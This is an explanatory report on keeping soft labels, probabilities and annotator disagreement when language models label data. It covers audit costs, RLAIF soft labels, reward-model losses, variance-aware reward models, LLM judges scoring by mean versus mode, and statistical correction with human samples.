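This estimate is imprecise. Chance variation in the unanimous sample alone gives a range of roughly 19% to 36%, but even at 36%, the flag would miss most contested posts.

The prompt should ask separately what percentage of annotators would choose each label, since stated percentages ranked items by human disagreement better than vote shares did in the tests by Ni and colleagues. The developer can then rank the posts in the audit sample by vote share, by stated percentage and by the split within a panel, and see which ranking finds the most contested posts for the same amount of human review. If none finds enough, the remaining options are to collect more human labels or to publish the labels with a warning that about 18% of the unanimous ones are contested.

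A useful record includes every raw sampled label, its reasoning, the prompt, the temperature and the exact model version. Bahuguna, for example, had saved only an average of the token probabilities for each answer, and had to draw 12,672 new samples to examine the probabilities of the answers themselves. The students whose data Ding analysed had not recorded which model versions they used, and nobody can now recover that information.

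For the 1,000 posts, the costs would be as follows:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Choose the product | A discussion with the people who will use the data |
| Audit 150 posts with ten people each | 1,500 human labels |
| Calculate recall | No further labels |
| Ask for a percentage on every post | 1,000 model answers |
| Store the samples | Space for 11,000 answers |
| Review the other 100 divided posts with ten people each | 1,000 human labels |

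The audit is the main expense, but it falls within the range that Pangakis and colleagues already recommend for checking accuracy, which comes to 500 to 2,500 labels with two experts. It would also cost about the same for 100,000 posts as for 1,000, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on sample size. Having ten people label everything would take 10,000 labels for the smaller collection and a million for the larger one.

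## Preference labels and AI judges: what is lost when only the winning label is kept

Developers usually use labels to train another model, rank chatbots or compute a statistical estimate. Chatbot developers, for example, collect preference labels, which record the better of two answers, and use them to train a reward model that scores any answer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score higher. If each label records only the winner, a pair of answers that divides people 60/40 has the same effect on the reward model as a pair on which everyone agrees.

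### Soft labels from a language model

In RLHF, people supply the preference labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets them from a language model, which is much cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot replies. They produced each label in three steps:

1. Show the model, Google's PaLM 2, a text and two candidate responses. On two of the three tasks, it first explains which response is better.
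2. Read off the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2".
3. Swap the order of the responses, repeat, and average each response's two probabilities.

The result is a soft label such as 60/40, and the researchers trained the reward model on it directly. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Soft labels from a language model can evidently work, but the study didn't compare them with hard labels, so it can't show how much the extra information helped.

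A 60/40 label from PaLM 2 reflects the model's own uncertainty, which need not match how annotators split. Some of that uncertainty comes from the order of the summaries. If the model gives 90% to whichever summary comes first, averaging over both orders produces a 50/50 label, even if every annotator would choose the same summary. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%.

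Lee and colleagues turned each soft label into a hard one and counted how often it matched a person's choice, but didn't compare the percentages with any split among human annotators. For summaries, they used only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident.

They also tested self-consistency on the summaries, but averaged the probabilities from several chains of thought instead of taking a vote. Agreement with people fell at every temperature they tried.

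| Chains of thought per pair | Temperature | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Four chains gave almost the same results as 16, so the temperature is a more likely cause of the drop than the averaging. Testing a single chain at each temperature would have shown which was responsible, but the researchers don't report such a test. They suspect that higher temperatures produce worse explanations. In one example at temperature 1, PaLM 2 said one summary mentioned some kittens' diagnosis, but only the other summary did.

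### Why a hard label keeps pushing the scores apart

Suppose six of ten people prefer answer A to answer B. Let Δ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The usual reward model, called a Bradley-Terry model, converts this gap into a probability that A wins:

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the label gives A a share *t*, the cross-entropy loss that training tries to minimize is

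$$L(\Delta) = -t\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − *t*, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the label's share. The best gap is therefore

$$\Delta^* = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a 60/40 label, this is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. For a hard label, *t* is 1 and the slope is negative at every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

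| Score gap | Predicted share preferring A | Loss with a 60/40 label | Loss with a hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.007 | 0.007 |

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this kind of training as adjusting the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data. In RLAIF, the model's probabilities would match PaLM 2's instead. With hard labels, the gap doesn't grow forever in practice, because training stops and the same model has to score many other pairs.

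A developer can preserve the disagreement with hard labels by keeping all ten. Six copies of the pair with A as the winner and four with B give the same average loss as one copy labeled 60/40.

### Reward models on pairs that divide people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested keeping every annotator's label and found that it was not enough. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several human preferences per pair of answers, annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. The disagreements mostly came from causes such as unclear requests or personal taste. For instance, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53.

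The researchers trained reward models either on majority labels or on every annotator's label, then checked whether a small score gap could identify the pairs annotators disagreed on. The table gives each model's accuracy at predicting preferences, followed by its AUROC for detecting those pairs, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer, majority labels | 66.3% / 0.458 | 68.3% / 0.482 |
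| One score per answer, all labels | 64.8% / 0.438 | 67.8% / 0.489 |
| A mean and a variance per answer, all labels | 66.4% / 0.615 | 68.4% / 0.582 |

When models gave each answer a single score, the gap between two answers' scores did not help identify pairs on which annotators disagreed, whichever labels the model had learned from. Another kind of single-score model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A chatbot trained with such a model gets almost as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everybody prefers.

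Part of the difficulty is that a single score has to represent both how good an answer is and how much people disagree about it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard reward model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Suppose people split evenly between the long and short necklace answers, so the two get the same score. A third answer copies the long one but adds a small mistake, and 95% of people prefer the long answer to this copy. Because the short answer has the same score as the long one, the model has to predict that 95% of people prefer the short answer to the flawed copy too. But many people who like detail might still choose the flawed copy.

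A model with a mean *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each answer has another way to express it. It predicts that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the prediction is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, but 60% when both are 2.8. This is the approach in the last row of the table. It detected divided pairs better than chance and was about as accurate as the ordinary model, although an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62 still leaves many divided pairs undetected.

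Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so preference labels alone can't determine the size of the standard deviations. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labelling whether each answer exceeds a low and a high quality threshold, which gives two equations for the two unknowns. They report better results than competing methods on four datasets. In their experiments, though, the threshold labels came from other reward models or AI judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on how those systems rate answers, not only on how people do.

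Another approach, described in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), is to train several reward models together so that their combined predictions match the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Standard training instead treats the minority's labels as noise around one true preference.

### AI judges and the likeliest score

Developers also use language models as judges to compare chatbots, and these judges usually output a single winner too. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of responses with different levels of human agreement and counted how often it chose a winner instead of a tie.

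| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Annotators disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often on the most divided pairs as on the agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot with a cautious policy would therefore lose points on a benchmark that used this judge, even though some annotators preferred its answers. The researchers propose removing divided pairs from general tests of ability, which is sensible if the tests are meant to measure skill rather than taste.

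A judge's probabilities contain more information than its chosen score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of using them. The mode is the most likely score, and the mean weights every possible score by its probability. Suppose a judge gives answers A and B each a 55% chance of a 7, with the other 45% on an 8 for A and on a 6 for B. The mode is 7 for both, so they tie. The means are 7.45 for A and 6.55 for B, so A wins.

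The researchers tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on two human-preference benchmarks. The judges scored answers separately, scored them in pairs, or chose between them, with and without a chain of thought. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9.

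| Judge | Mode | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 88.0% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 85.1% | 87.4% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no chain of thought | 72.2% | 79.3% | 7.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought | 69.6% | 72.7% | 3.1 points |

Most of the gain comes from ties. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean gave the right answer on 72% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so using the mean on these pairs adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points.

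Chain of thought shrank the gain because it concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039. The judge wrote one explanation per answer, and its probabilities reflected only that explanation, not the others it might have written. When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, the judges were more accurate without chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, smaller models often needed the reasoning when choosing directly between two answers, and some did far worse without it.

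When a judge chooses between two answers in both orders, it matters whether its two verdicts are combined before or after each is reduced to a hard label. If the judge gives A 90% in one order and 40% in the other, the hard labels cancel out, but the average is 65% for A. When Llama could also declare a tie, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. After averaging, the mean and the mode always give the same winner if only two labels are possible.

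These gains show that probabilities help a judge find the preferred answer, but not that they describe disagreement, because the accuracy tests used pairs with one agreed winner. Wang and colleagues examined disagreement on 961 pairs with several human judgements each. The correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's judgements and the spread of people's was only 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the format. For Llama's direct choices, it was about zero. A developer who stores an AI judge's probabilities therefore gets a better estimate of the winner, but only weak evidence of which pairs people disagree on.

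### Estimates that combine machine and human labels

Social scientists often label texts to compare groups, such as whether hate speech is more common on Twitter than on Reddit. They may have a language model label every text and use a smaller sample labeled by people to correct its errors. *Beyond Hard Labels* tests whether keeping the model's probabilities helps with this. The data were 3,575 news sentences, 2,974 online comments and 4,271 reports of protests. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each stated a probability for every category, and the hard label was the category with the highest probability.

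The correction replaces each text's label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's label or probability, $Y_i$ is the human label, $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the text was in the human sample. Suppose people label one comment in ten, and the model gives a comment a 60% probability of being hateful. If a person calls it hateful, the corrected value is 0.6 + 0.4/0.1 = 4.6. If nobody labels it, the value stays at 0.6. Neither value is meaningful alone, but the average over many possible samples is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, which is the human label.

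The correction removes the model's bias whether its labels are soft or hard, but the estimate varies more with the choice of sample when the model's values are farther from the human labels. If people call 60% of such comments hateful, the average squared distance from the human labels is 0.24 for a soft label of 0.6 and 0.40 for a hard label of 1.

The table shows the error in the estimated differences between groups, in percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 5. Each cell gives the error with hard labels first, then with soft labels. Direct correction applies the formula unchanged, while learned correction first trains a small model on the human sample to predict human labels from the language model's output.

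| Method | Hate speech | Protest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample only | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Direct correction | 5.67 / 4.84 | 5.34 / 4.38 |
| Learned correction | 4.81 / 4.66 | 4.26 / 4.09 |
| No human labels | 5.51 / 5.16 | 3.47 / 3.46 |

With direct correction, hard labels gave a worse estimate than ignoring the language model, and soft labels gave a better one. Soft labels reduced the error in all nine comparisons across the three models and three datasets, by 3.4% to 20.8% with direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with learned correction. With learned correction and small samples, researchers could reach the same accuracy using about 6% to 12% fewer human labels on the news and protest data. On the hate speech data, the reduction at 150 comments ranged from almost nothing to 5.7%.

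Soft labels were less reliable without human labels, beating hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. Uncorrected estimates were sometimes the most accurate, as the last row shows, but a researcher without human labels can't know when they are.

Even in this study, the news and hate-speech estimates concern the category that most annotators chose, so they don't measure how many people would disagree. The researchers separately compared the model outputs with annotators' votes and found that the models' probabilities matched the votes more closely than their hard labels did. On hate speech, Claude's average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators was 0.178 with its probabilities and 0.232 with its hard labels. The other models and the news data showed the same pattern.

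### When a hard label is the better choice

Hard labels are simpler because they need only one short answer and any program can count them. Token probabilities are harder to get because some providers restrict access to them. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 99, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which left out 10% to 12% of the probability when the judge gave no explanation.

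Hard labels can also be more accurate if the probabilities are poor. Suppose a model says 60% for a group of comments but its preferred label matches the human one 90% of the time. The average squared distance from the human labels is 0.18 for the stated probability and 0.10 for the hard label. In general, if a model states a probability *p* for its preferred label, and that label is right a share *q* of the time, the soft label is closer only when

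$$q < \frac{1+p}{2}$$

For a stated 60%, the hard label is closer once the model is right more than 80% of the time.

The evidence from reward models also partly supports hard labels. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, single-score models trained on majority labels predicted preferences slightly better than those trained on every label. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that training a standard reward model on soft labels lowered its RewardBench score by 0.4 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and concludes that soft labels are difficult to use effectively. Majority labels may be good enough if a developer only needs to know which answer usually wins.

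Some decisions require one answer, such as whether a platform should remove a post, but the right answer may still depend on how annotators split. A strict platform might remove posts that at least 30% of people find hateful, while a permissive one might require 70%. The strict platform would remove the lake post, at 60%, and the permissive one would leave it up. A developer with a reliable soft label can apply either rule, or change the rule later, but one who stored only "hateful" can't apply either.
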